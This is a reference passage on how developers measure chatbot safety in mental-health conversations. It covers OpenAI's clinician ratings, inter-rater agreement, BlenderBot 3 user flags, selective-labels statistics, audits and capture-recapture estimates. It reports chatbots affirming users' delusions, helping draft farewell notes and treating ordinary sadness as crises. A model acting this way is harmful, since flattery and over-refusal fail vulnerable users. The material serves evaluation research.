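These calculations combine results from different sets of conversations, so they are only a rough check. The clinicians may have held the replies to a higher standard than the one in the taxonomies. They also disagreed with one another, which can make a real improvement look smaller.

Training may not account for all of the improvement in the traffic estimates. OpenAI attributes the fall in the suicide and self-harm estimate to the improved model and "additional safeguards". Around the same time, it expanded access to crisis hotlines and began moving some sensitive conversations to safer models. A developer that only retrained its chatbot might therefore see a smaller improvement.

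OpenAI's published results leave out over-caution. All three measures concern people who show signs of trouble, so they wouldn't show whether the model had begun to treat ordinary sadness as an emergency or an unusual religious belief as a delusion. BlenderBot's safety scores similarly didn't show that the chatbot had learned to deflect harmless conversations.

### Finding rare conversations

OpenAI has to find the relevant conversations before it can estimate failures in production traffic. It estimated that, of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Such attachment appeared in 0.03% of messages. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* puts weekly users at 800 million, so 0.07% would be 560,000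 people and 0.15% would be 1.2 million. The groups overlap because some people show more than one kind of sign.

OpenAI tolerates false alarms so that its detector misses fewer of these conversations. Counting the flags would therefore overstate the number of such conversations, by a factor of about eleven in the worked example near the start of this reference. OpenAI doesn't explain how it corrected for such errors, and it warns that its estimates may change materially.

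Missed conversations also affect the estimated improvement. Suppose the detector could find the conversations containing 70 of every 100 undesired replies before the update. If the update cut those 70 by 65% but left the other 30 unchanged, the true reduction would be about 45%. The model might well improve less on the missed cases, since distress expressed indirectly is harder for both the detector and the chatbot to recognise. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its blocking classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

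Hospital records can't yet provide an independent check on OpenAI's figures. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* found AI-related worsening of psychosis in 0.013% of patients with a recorded psychosis diagnosis, which its researchers consider consistent with those figures. But the similarity is probably a coincidence, because the researchers counted patients whose records linked their symptoms to a chatbot, while OpenAI counted users who showed possible symptoms for any reason.

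### When clinicians disagree

Two clinicians who rated the same reply agreed on whether it was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI calls this fair agreement. Some of it would have occurred by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*).

Here *A* is the actual rate of agreement and *C* is the rate expected by chance. If both clinicians rejected half of all replies, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and 74% agreement would give a kappa of 0.48, where 1 is perfect. If both rejected a fifth, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would drop to 0.19. OpenAI doesn't publish the numbers needed to tell which case is closer to the truth. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model agreed with clinical experts on 78% to 87% of counselling dialogues, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

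Random errors by the clinicians could explain much of the gap between their results and the traffic estimate. If every reply is either good or bad, and each clinician independently misjudges 15% of them, two clinicians would agree 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), in the middle of OpenAI's range. If the true share of bad replies fell from 40% to 14%, a reduction of 65%, these clinicians would report a fall from 43% to about 25%, a reduction of only 42%, so their ratings would understate the improvement.

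But the disagreement may not be random. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four models, including the August GPT-5, without knowing which model wrote each one. They had a detailed rubric and 90 minutes of training. Their reliability on the eight parts of the rubric ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. They disagreed most about psychosis, suicide and self-harm, and least about attention-deficit disorder.

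One part of the rubric asked whether the chatbot had been clear about its limits. The strictest psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 out of 5. Of the replies that the most lenient psychiatrist gave a 4, the strictest gave 96% a 2. In interviews, the strictest said a reply earned a high mark only if it reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The most lenient was satisfied if the chatbot didn't claim to provide therapy and suggested professional help.

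The model's reply about the aircraft recommends seeing a professional but doesn't mention that it comes from an AI. The lenient psychiatrist would probably approve of it and the strict one mark it down. If a developer averaged their scores, it would train towards a 3, a score neither psychiatrist thinks the reply deserves. More raters wouldn't help, because the psychiatrists disagree about what a chatbot ought to tell people.

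This evidence comes from three psychiatrists and invented prompts. The reliability statistic also falls when all the replies are of similar quality, even if raters differ only slightly. Disagreement was among the highest on the replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, where ratings typically deviated by about 0.6 points on the five-point scale. Still, the pattern on that one question is too regular to be explained by carelessness.

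A narrower rubric can produce much better agreement. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated simulated conversations about suicide risk on specific points, such as whether the chatbot guided the user to human care. Their reliability was 0.77, and a model judge reached 0.81 against their consensus. Clinicians may therefore agree fairly well on whether a reply contains certain safety essentials, but less well on whether it is good overall.

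For these reasons, a developer shouldn't treat one clinician's reply as the only correct one. A second clinician could check each reply for the essentials, such as not endorsing the delusion and pointing the user to real help. The developer could keep several acceptable replies that differ in tone and directness. The developer would have to settle the remaining disputes itself, such as whether to remind users that they are talking to an AI, and write its decisions into its policy.

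### From ideal replies to clinicians' criteria

Clinicians may also be more useful for defining good replies than for writing them. In 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), OpenAI found its models already wrote better replies to the test cases than experts did. Meta had reached a similar view of its annotators while training Llama 2.

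OpenAI took the approach further with *Introducing MentalHealthBench*, published on 23 September 2026. It notes that earlier tests concentrated on emergencies and applied broad criteria set in advance. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* describes the new test, which has 1,215 synthetic conversations and involved more than 80 licensed psychologists and psychiatrists from 22 countries. For each conversation, two specialists independently wrote criteria and a third reviewed them. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, depending on its clinical importance.

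This lets the experts deal with disagreements before anyone scores a reply. Different good replies can also meet the same criteria. More than half of the conversations (53.5%) are not acute, so the test can penalise a chatbot that treats everyday stress as a crisis. OpenAI found that models still had trouble asking for the right context and judging how urgent a situation was.

GPT-5.6 Sol applied criteria that people had written. Diario TI cautions that OpenAI designed the test, chose the grader and published the results, so the scores aren't an independent clinical validation. Research on model judges in this field is mixed. The judge in the suicide-risk study did well, but *CounselBench* (2025), a study with 100 mental health professionals, found that model judges consistently overrated replies and missed safety problems that the professionals noticed. OpenAI's automated scores from October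 2025 could have the same bias.

### Risk that becomes clear over time

The October ratings applied to individual replies, but a conversation can become dangerous gradually. In August 2025, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, then give a harmful answer many messages later. In October, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations.

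OpenAI announced two further changes in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026). It had trained ChatGPT to interpret each request in light of earlier warning signs, and introduced *safety summaries*, short notes that a model writes about safety-relevant parts of earlier conversations. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. For example, if a user writes one evening that he wants to hurt a colleague and asks in a new chat the next day when an office car park usually empties, the question would look ordinary without a summary of the first chat.

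Psychiatrists and psychologists, including specialists in suicide prevention and forensic psychology, advised on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to include and how long to consider it. This time, OpenAI doesn't mention clinicians writing replies or rating the results.

In internal tests of long conversations, safe replies improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the warning signs came from separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% and 52% respectively. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates or say whether these are relative increases or percentage points. Either way, a 50% improvement means ChatGPT had previously given the intended reply in at most two-thirds of the test conversations, far below the 95% reliability reported seven months earlier. The difference is presumably because the new test focused on cases where the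 danger was clear only from the context.

In more than 4,000 evaluations that OpenAI ran, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A factual mistake could affect several later conversations, for instance if a summary recorded a novelist's research as a plan. OpenAI reports that in everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

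This kind of context makes replacement replies harder to produce. Jiang and colleagues cut a conversation at the first failure and keep everything before it. For the question about the car park, the training example would also need the safety summary, or the model would learn to be suspicious of an innocent question. When a user's delusion grows over weeks, each reply may be only slightly too agreeable, leaving no obvious first failure to cut at.

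In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the same 30 messages over 30 days, in which a user progresses from mildly strange experiences to psychotic ideas. They recommend judging when a model detects the problem, whether it stays consistent afterwards and whether it responds appropriately. Choosing where to insert a replacement reply would also require the first judgement, and clinicians could easily disagree about it.

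### Outside tests before and after the update

*Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, by Elaine Shen and colleagues, is the best-controlled clinical study. It tested three versions of ChatGPT on 28 and 29 August 2025, shortly before the October update. Clinicians rated replies to 79 prompts with signs of psychosis and 79 similar but neutral ones, without knowing which version had replied. With the paid GPT-5, the odds of a worse rating were about nine times as high for the psychotic prompts as for the neutral ones, and with the free version they were 43 times as high.

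Odds can make a difference sound larger than probabilities do. If 10% of neutral prompts had received a poor reply, ninefold odds would mean that 50% of psychotic prompts did, which is five times as many. The researchers still considered every version's failure rate clinically unacceptable. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) reports that they also acknowledged that newer versions had appeared by the time the study was published in March 2026.

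Criticism continued after the update. eWeek's *New Research Warns ChatGPT-5 Still Gives Dangerous Advice to Mentally Ill Users* (2025) described a test of the free ChatGPT by experts from King's College London and the Association of Clinical Psychologists UK. A psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist played characters with various symptoms. Ruth Lawes reported for the British broadcaster LBC that they found the chatbot "affirmed, enabled and failed to challenge" delusional beliefs. A few role-plays can't establish how often this happens, but they show that trained clinicians could still get such replies without an elaborate attack.

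Newer models did clearly better in later tests. 404 Media reported on a study in which researchers posed as a user who believed the world was a computer simulation and talked to several chatbots for up to 116 turns. GPT-4o was among the riskiest, while GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were safer. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI now reports that its newer models follow policy in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model.

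Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, published the largest outside evaluation on 31 August 2026. Its researchers simulated over 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 versions of models from eight companies. More than 30 clinical experts helped define and validate the 14 behaviours that automated judges looked for. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the conversations, while the newest models did so in about 2% to 36%. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide.

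OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access, which it disclosed in detail. The older models were available only through developer interfaces, without the original apps' safeguards. Even so, the improvement is too large to dismiss. It also seems to extend beyond OpenAI, so it can't be attributed specifically to the replies OpenAI's clinicians wrote.

Many of the remaining failures arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with creative writing when details suggested it was about the user's own suicide, and occasionally helped write farewell notes. A classifier could mistake such a request for ordinary fiction or correspondence, and a satisfied user would have no reason to complain. Transluce classes the creative writing as a grey area, so clinicians might disagree about how to rewrite the reply.

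In October 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the advocacy group Common Sense Media had found failures in five areas. Three days later, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that the system meant to warn parents hadn't done so. Better replacement replies wouldn't fix a missed alert, because the software has to detect the danger before it can notify anyone.

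## Estimating what flags miss: the selective labels problem

A developer has to check unflagged conversations to find out how many failures its flags miss, but few companies publish the results. Meta did for BlenderBot 3. Xu and colleagues report how often users pressed thumbs-down and how often crowdworkers reading a sample of messages judged the chatbot's replies to be bad. Together, these figures give a rough estimate of the share of failures that users flagged.

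### How many bad replies BlenderBot 3's users flagged

In the conversations Meta analysed, the chatbot sent 2,762,243 messages, and crowdworkers judged 1.1% of their sample inappropriate. If the sample was representative, there were about 30,400 inappropriate messages. Users marked 2,272 messages as inappropriate. Crowdworkers checked all of these and judged 54%, or about 1,230, to be bad. Users therefore gave a valid flag of this kind to roughly 4% of the inappropriate messages (1,230 / 30,400).

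The table extends the calculation to bad replies of every kind. Crowdworkers checked only a sample of the other groups, so the last column is an estimate.

| User's rating | Replies | Share crowdworkers judged bad | Estimated bad replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down, inappropriate | 2,272 | 54.2% | 1,230 |
| Thumbs-down, off topic | 21,584 | 61.6% | 13,300 |
| Thumbs-down, nonsensical | 26,747 | 46.8% | 12,500 |
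| Thumbs-down, other | 5,195 | 29.5% | 1,530 |
| Thumbs-up | 51,338 | 10.3% | 5,290 |
| None | 2,637,942 | 17.5% | 461,600 |

By this estimate, about 6% of bad replies got a thumbs-down. Only 51% of the thumbs-downs went to replies that the crowdworkers also considered bad. Users gave a thumbs-up to another 5,290 bad replies, about one in six of the bad replies they rated.

The 4% figure for inappropriate messages is less certain. It relies on the crowdworkers' majority verdict, but a user may take offence at something that three strangers overlook. Some of the 1,230 messages may have been bad for another reason, such as being off topic, which would make the true share lower. Users may also have reported inappropriate messages under another heading, which would make it higher. The published flag rate of 0.1% implies about 2,780 flags instead of 2,272, which would raise the estimate to 5%.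 Finally, the 1.1% is probably based on about 70 messages out of some 6,200, so sampling error alone could put the estimate anywhere from about 3% to 5%. These problems could plausibly halve or double the estimate, but users would still have failed to flag the great majority of inappropriate messages.

Users also flagged some failures much more reliably than others. Inappropriate replies were about four times as common in adversarial conversations as in standard ones, yet users marked almost the same share of messages as inappropriate in both (0.104% and 0.099%). After allowing for false flags, users flagged about 9% of the inappropriate replies in standard conversations and 2% in adversarial ones, where people trying to provoke an insult have little reason to report it. Adversarial conversations therefore accounted for only 28% of the valid flags, although they contained about 62% of the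 inappropriate replies.

### What selective labels are

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this difficulty its name. Its main example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant would turn up for his hearing only if the judge releases him. Court records therefore contain outcomes only for the people judges chose to release, who aren't a random sample of defendants.

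Let *X* be a chatbot conversation, *Y* whether it contains an unsafe reply, and *S* whether it was flagged. A developer wants to know P(*X*, *Y*), the mix of safe and unsafe conversations in all its traffic. If reviewers read only flagged conversations, the training data follow P(*X*, *Y* | *S* = 1), the mix among flagged conversations. A classifier trained on these data estimates how likely a flagged conversation is to be unsafe. Its estimates may be wrong for the rest of the traffic.

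In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering the problem while advising a company that made small loans. The company knew whether an applicant had repaid only if a loan officer had approved the loan. D'Amour could therefore check an AI system's decision to reject someone the officers had approved, but not its decision to approve someone they had rejected.

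A lender knows which applicants it turned down, but a developer that trains only on flagged chats doesn't know which of the others contain failures. Those failed conversations not only lack labels but also never enter the training data, and nobody writes replacement replies for them. The developer is better off in one respect, because a reviewer who has permission to read an unflagged conversation can often tell whether the reply was unsafe, while a lender can never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

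### Misleading patterns among reviewed cases

In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) show how badly selective labels can mislead a medical model. They trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to predict which patients would need a stent or bypass surgery. The training labels came only from patients doctors had sent for an invasive test.

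Among tested patients, the models scored between 0.740 and 0.770, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. Among untested patients, they scored between 0.381 and 0.478 at predicting serious heart problems in the next 30 days, which is worse than guessing.

The researchers think the drop occurs because a doctor who sees a normal ECG orders the invasive test only if something else is worrying, such as the patient's symptoms. Tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore sicker than other people with normal ECGs, and a model can learn to treat a normal ECG as a warning sign. The two groups' scores also measure different outcomes, which may account for part of the drop. But models trained on conditions that show up clearly on an ECG still scored between 0.680 and 0.709, so this difference probably isn't the main cause.

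Flagged chats could produce the same kind of false pattern. Suppose 1,000 conversations look alarming and a classifier flags them all, but only 100 are unsafe. Another 100,000 look harmless, but 100 of these are unsafe too. Among these harmless-looking conversations, users report 20 unsafe ones and 10 safe ones. If reviewers read only the flagged and reported conversations, they will find that 10% of the alarming ones and 67% of the harmless-looking ones are unsafe. A classifier trained only on these would learn that conversations are more likely to be unsafe if they look harmless, although only 0.1% of all harmless-looking conversations are unsafe.

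Selection can even reverse a bias. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) considers police officers who search white pedestrians only when they behave suspiciously, but search Black pedestrians on weaker evidence. Searches of Black pedestrians will turn up contraband less often than if the officers had been unbiased, so an algorithm trained on the search results will rate Black pedestrians as lower risks. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the more biased the officers are against a group, the more the algorithm favours it. It also shows that the algorithm keeps the officers' bias against the group if the developer trains it to predict the officers' decisions, or assumes that people who weren't searched had no contraband.

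Suppose, for example, that a chatbot has 10,000 conversations on each of two topics, and 100 on each topic are unsafe. Flags pick out 200 conversations on the first topic, 60 of them unsafe, and 2,000 on the second, 90 of them unsafe. The table shows the rates a new classifier would learn.

| What the classifier learns to predict | First topic, flagged sparingly | Second topic, flagged heavily |
|---|---|---|
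| Whether a reviewed conversation is unsafe | 30% | 4.5% |
| Whether a conversation gets a flag | 2% | 20% |
| Whether a conversation is unsafe, counting unflagged ones as safe | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| True share of unsafe conversations | 1% | 1% |

Training only on reviewed conversations makes the heavily flagged topic look safer than the other topic. Counting unflagged conversations as safe makes it look more dangerous, as the old flags did, although this also supplies plenty of harmless examples.

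Rambachan and Roth's result concerns predictions, and a chatbot trained on replacement replies may behave differently. If triage discards the false alarms, the second topic contributes 90 corrected failures and no harmless conversations, so the chatbot may refuse too many requests on that topic. Keeping the 1,910 false alarms as examples of requests to answer would help prevent this.

### Reweighting and its two conditions

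The standard statistical correction is to give each flagged case a weight of

1 / P(*S* = 1 | *X*),

the inverse of its chance of getting a flag. Suppose users make 100 open requests for secret access to someone's accounts, and flags catch 80 of the resulting failures. Another 100 failures follow requests in ordinary words, such as "set up my sister's messages on my laptop", and flags catch 5. The weights are 1.25 and 20, so the 80 cases and the 5 cases each count as 100, and the training data have the right proportions again.

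For this to work, the chance of a flag must depend only on what the developer has recorded, but it often depends on things the developer hasn't recorded too. Suppose a chatbot recommends a painkiller that is fine for most people but dangerous for someone with kidney disease. A user who has the disease but hasn't mentioned it notices the danger and presses thumbs-down. Most other users see nothing wrong. The advice then looks much more dangerous in the flagged chats than it is for users in general, and weights calculated from the text can't correct this because the flagged and unflagged chats have the same text.

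Every kind of case must also have some chance of getting a flag. A classifier with a fixed threshold breaks this condition. If it flags only conversations that score at least 0.8, a conversation that scores 0.79 has no chance of a flag, and its weight would be 1 divided by 0. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that the condition rarely holds under selective labels, because people never select the cases they consider obvious. A model can then only extrapolate to those cases from the ones it has.

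Such blind spots can be large. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, a 2026 audit of detectors used to evaluate AI agents, found one type of behaviour that the detector's rule could not represent. This behaviour made up between 10% and 85% of the fault events that could be classified.

*Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) points out that very small chances of being flagged also cause trouble. Suppose each of 100 failures a month has a 0.1% chance of being flagged, so a flagged case has a weight of 1,000. In about 90% of months, no case would be flagged, and the developer would estimate that there had been no failures. In most other months, one case would be flagged, and the estimate would be 1,000. The estimates are correct on average, but none is close to 100. For training, the developer would usually have either no example or a single example that counted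 as much as 1,000 ordinary ones.

### How repeated training hides the remaining failures

The problem can grow when a developer retrains its chatbot several times on flagged failures. The following toy model uses invented numbers to show how.

A chatbot has two types of failure, each occurring 100 times per million conversations. Flags catch 80% of the first type and 5% of the second. Each round of training removes half of the remaining failures of the first type and 3% of the second, roughly in proportion to the share flags catch. If flags catch a share *c* of a type and each round removes a share *r*, then after *n* rounds that type occurs 100(1 − *r*)^*n* times per million conversations, and flags catch *c* times that number.

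| Rounds of training | First type | Second type | All failures | Correct flags | Share of failures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 85 | 43% |
| 1 | 50 | 97 | 147 | 45 | 31% |
| 2 | 25 | 94 | 119 | 25 | 21% |
| 3 | 12.5 | 91 | 104 | 15 | 14% |
| 4 | 6 | 89 | 95 | 9 | 10% |

After four rounds, flags have fallen by 89% but failures by only 53%. A developer that tracked only its flags would conclude that it had almost solved the problem. The classifier still detects each type as well as it did before, but it catches a smaller share of all failures because training has removed most of the ones it could catch, and 93% of the remaining failures are of the second type.

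Each new round also has fewer flagged failures to train on. The first had 85 per million conversations, and a fifth would have 9. The developer might reasonably decide to stop at this point, although 95 failures per million conversations remain.

A better classifier could make the trend look worse. If the developer improved the classifier after the fourth round so that it caught half of the second type, flags would rise from 9 to 49 per million while the number of failures stayed the same. Flag counts from before and after such a change aren't comparable unless the developer runs the old classifier alongside the new one for a while.

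The model is much simpler than reality. Failures don't fall into two distinct types, users change what they ask, and training on one type may reduce failures of the other by more than 3%.

### Random audits

The most dependable way to find missed failures is to read conversations picked at random, because each one has a known chance of selection. Meta's crowdworkers did this for BlenderBot 3. A reward model trained on 1,931 of their labels scored 82.5% in Meta's validation test, slightly better than one trained on more than 94,000 user ratings. As before, the test favoured the crowdworkers' labels, and some of those labels covered replies that users had rated.

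Meta's audit was productive because about 17% of the replies were bad and 1.1% were inappropriate. Finding rarer failures takes a much larger audit. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one case of a failure that occurs at rate *p*, reviewers must read about 3/*p* conversations. Each type of failure in the toy model starts at a rate of 1 in 10,000, so reviewers would have to read 30,000 conversations, which takes 1,000 hours at two minutes each. A developer could have a strong model read the random sample first and pass doubtful conversations to human reviewers, but the audit would then miss any failures the model didn't notice.

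An audit also provides weaker evidence if its cases resemble one another. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a detector for AI agents raised no false alarms in 207 runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate of false alarms would probably be below 1.4%. But the runs covered only 25 different claims, which raises that limit to about 11%. An audit of several hundred chats from a few dozen heavy users would have the same weakness.

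The same researchers tested the detector by planting known failures, and it found all 32 with one model and all 21 with another. But they warn that the planted failures were exactly the kind the detector's rules target. Testing flags on invented failures measures only how well they catch failures that the developer's staff can imagine.

### Varying the thresholds

A less burdensome option is to make flagging partly random. Rateike and colleagues discuss this for university admissions, where a university learns how an applicant performs only if it admits her. Under an exploring policy, every applicant has at least a small chance of admission, so no type of applicant is completely excluded from the data. Admitting a weak student is expensive, but reviewing a low-scoring chat takes only a few minutes and sacrifices some of the user's privacy.

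For instance, a developer could use a lower threshold on a randomly chosen tenth of its traffic. If reviewers found, in 100,000 of these conversations, 5 failures that the usual threshold would have missed, there would be about 50 such failures per million conversations. This method would still miss failures that score below the lower threshold, so the developer should also review a few conversations from that range.

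Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences between decision-makers in a similar way. Some judges release more defendants than others, so outcomes are available for some people whom a stricter judge would have jailed. Their method, called contraction, uses these outcomes to compare an algorithm with the judges. It works only if cases are assigned to strict and lenient judges more or less at random. A developer could use differences between reviewers in the same way, provided it doesn't give all the difficult chats to the same people.

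A developer can also compare two flagging systems without knowing how many failures either one misses. D'Amour explains that a randomised trial measures the difference in performance between two decision systems even when many outcomes are missing. Suppose a developer assigns conversations to one of two classifiers at random, and reviewers confirm 90 failures per million from the first and 120 from the second. The two halves of the traffic should contain about the same number of failures, so the second classifier misses about 30 fewer per million, though the developer still doesn't know how many it misses in total.

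Without further assumptions, flags give only a very wide range for the share of conversations that contain failures. If reviewers read 2% of conversations and confirm failures in 0.01% of all conversations, the true share could be anywhere from 0.01% to 98.01%.

### Estimating the total from two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have applied the method, called capture-recapture, to bugs. If one detector finds *a* failures, a second finds *b*, and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total is

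*N* = *ab* / *m*.

Suppose a classifier finds 60 failures, users report 30, and 18 are in both groups. The estimated total is 60 × 30 / 18 = 100. Together, the two sources found 72 different failures, so about 28 remain undetected.

The developer has to record which source flagged each conversation, not only whether it was flagged. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), a statistical study of inspectors who overlook defects, notes that the method needs the number of defects found by both inspectors and the number found by each alone.

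The formula also assumes that the detectors work independently and that all failures are equally easy to find. Suppose there are 200 failures, and 100 of them are so subtle that neither the classifier nor the users detect them. The classifier catches 60% of the 100 obvious ones and users catch 30%, which gives the same counts as before. The estimate is therefore still 100, which is the correct number of obvious failures but leaves out all the subtle ones.

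With chatbots, the estimate could also be too high. Classifiers catch dangerous instructions, but the people who asked for those instructions rarely complain about getting them. If this reduced the overlap from 18 to 3, the estimate would rise to 600. A developer would get a better estimate by comparing two different ways of detecting the same failures, such as a classifier and reviewers who can't see its scores.

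With several detectors, a developer can use a formula that statistician Anne Chao published in 1984. If exactly one detector finds *f*₁ of the failures and exactly two find *f*₂, the number still undiscovered is at least about

*f*₁² / (2*f*₂).

If 40 failures were each found by only one detector and 20 by two, the formula estimates that at least about 40 more remain. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses it to estimate how many useful prompt changes a search has yet to find, and describes the result as a minimum. Treating the estimate as a minimum also suits safety work, because a low estimate doesn't show that few failures remain.

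### Filling in the missing labels

Researchers have proposed several ways to guess the missing labels without reading more cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose trusting experts where the experts consistently agree. Their study used a child-abuse hotline where staff decide which calls to investigate. If staff almost never investigate a certain kind of call, the researchers label such calls as low risk and add them to the training data. In a partly simulated dataset, this corrected serious errors that didn't show up in a test on investigated calls alone. In the real data, it made almost no difference to overall performance.

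The method assumes the experts agree because they are right. For a chatbot, it might be reasonable to treat conversations about pasta recipes as safe if reviewers have always dismissed flags on them. But a classifier that never flags a certain kind of conversation may not have been trained on it. If the absence of flags were treated as expert agreement, any harmful conversations the classifier missed would be labeled safe in the training data.

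In *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, Chang and Wiens (2024) instead have a model estimate the missing labels. They study medical data in which untested patients count as healthy. Their model learns from tested patients, estimates the chance that each untested patient is ill, and trains again on these estimates, called pseudo-labels. It also accounts for how likely each patient was to be tested. In simulations and on a task based on hospital records, the method reduced bias between groups of patients without lowering overall accuracy. However, it can't learn about patients who had no chance of being tested, so it doesn't solve the problem of fixed thresholds.

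A related approach, positive-unlabelled learning, treats confirmed failures as known positives and everything else as unknown rather than safe. According to *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning*, many versions allow the chance that a positive is labelled, P(*S* = 1 | *X*, *Y* = 1), to vary from case to case. For flags, this is the recall for each kind of failure. A developer could use this recall to correct its estimates, but someone has to look for unflagged failures to measure it.

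User feedback adds a further complication because people usually give none. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a user who likes an answer but doesn't copy it. Some correction methods assume that feedback is a fair sample of users' opinions, and others need clear negative ratings. The paper argues that neither kind works when a developer has only signals such as copying.

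BlenderBot's ratings show how little such signals reveal on their own. Users gave a thumbs-up to about 2.3% of replies and a thumbs-down to 2.2%, so a simple count suggests that half the replies were good. Crowdworkers put the figure at 83%. Even if every rating had been correct, the two percentages would fit very different situations:

| Share of replies that are good | Chance that a good reply gets a thumbs-up | Chance that a bad reply gets a thumbs-down |
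|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.6% | 4.4% |
| 83% | 2.8% | 13% |
| 95% | 2.4% | 44% |

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) deals with this by adding outside information about roughly how often users press thumbs-up and how much more readily they press thumbs-down. On a public dataset, its estimates of quality were within 4 to 13 percentage points of the truth, while the simple count for BlenderBot was off by about 33 points. But with errors that large, the method would be of little use for a failure that occurs in 0.01% of replies, and it was tested on simulated user choices rather than real ones.

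### Whether training reaches failures that nobody flagged

The selective labels problem matters less if a model generalises, meaning that it learns something from flagged failures that also prevents unflagged ones.

BlenderBot 3 offers some evidence that this happens. In one experiment, Meta trained a reward model only on users' ratings, then used it to label all the replies that users hadn't rated. Training the small chatbot on these labels raised its quality score to 89.5%, close to the 90.4% it reached with a reward model also trained on crowdworker data and safety datasets. The reward model therefore learned a good deal from the ratings about unrated replies. But the score mostly reflects ordinary faults, such as nonsense and repetition, so it is weak evidence about safety.

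Results for the full-size chatbot are harder to interpret. Crowdworkers, who judged every reply they were shown, found 62% fewer bad replies after the retraining, while users' thumbs-downs fell by only 14%. Unlike in the toy model, flags understated the improvement. One likely reason is that users gave many thumbs-downs to good replies, which removing bad replies wouldn't reduce. Meta had also trained on crowdworkers' labels for messages without ratings, so the improvement doesn't show what flags alone could have achieved.

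Other evidence is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues nearly eliminated Claude's harmful acts in their tests by training it on conversations about quite different situations. But BlenderBot's safety classifier improved greatly on messages from the deployment while getting worse at detecting messages that people had written to fool a classifier. None of this research measured whether training a deployed chatbot on flagged replies changed how often it produced a type of unsafe reply that the flags had missed.

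A developer can't tell from flag counts how much training reduces the second type of failure. If each round of training in the toy model removed 30% of these failures instead of 3%, total failures would fall by 85% after four rounds instead of 53%. Flags would fall by 93% instead of 89%, a difference the developer could easily mistake for normal variation. To tell the two cases apart, the developer would have to measure failures in conversations that nobody flagged, for example by replaying ordinary traffic through the new model.

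## Testing on unflagged traffic: OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

OpenAI has begun to replay ordinary traffic through new models before releasing them, a method it calls Deployment Simulation. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) introduces the method, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments behind it. OpenAI still uses an older test, the Production Benchmarks, which takes only difficult cases from real traffic, and the same model can look different on the two tests.

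### Production Benchmarks

OpenAI created the Production Benchmarks in 2025 because its models already scored almost perfectly on its standard safety test, so the test could no longer measure small improvements. It built the benchmarks around conversations that its existing models handled badly. The score is the share of replies that contain nothing OpenAI's policies forbid. The company runs the test without the filters that protect ChatGPT's users.

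In the September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol across its safety evaluations. The scores for Sol and two earlier models come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026).

| Category | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 97.1% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 100% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
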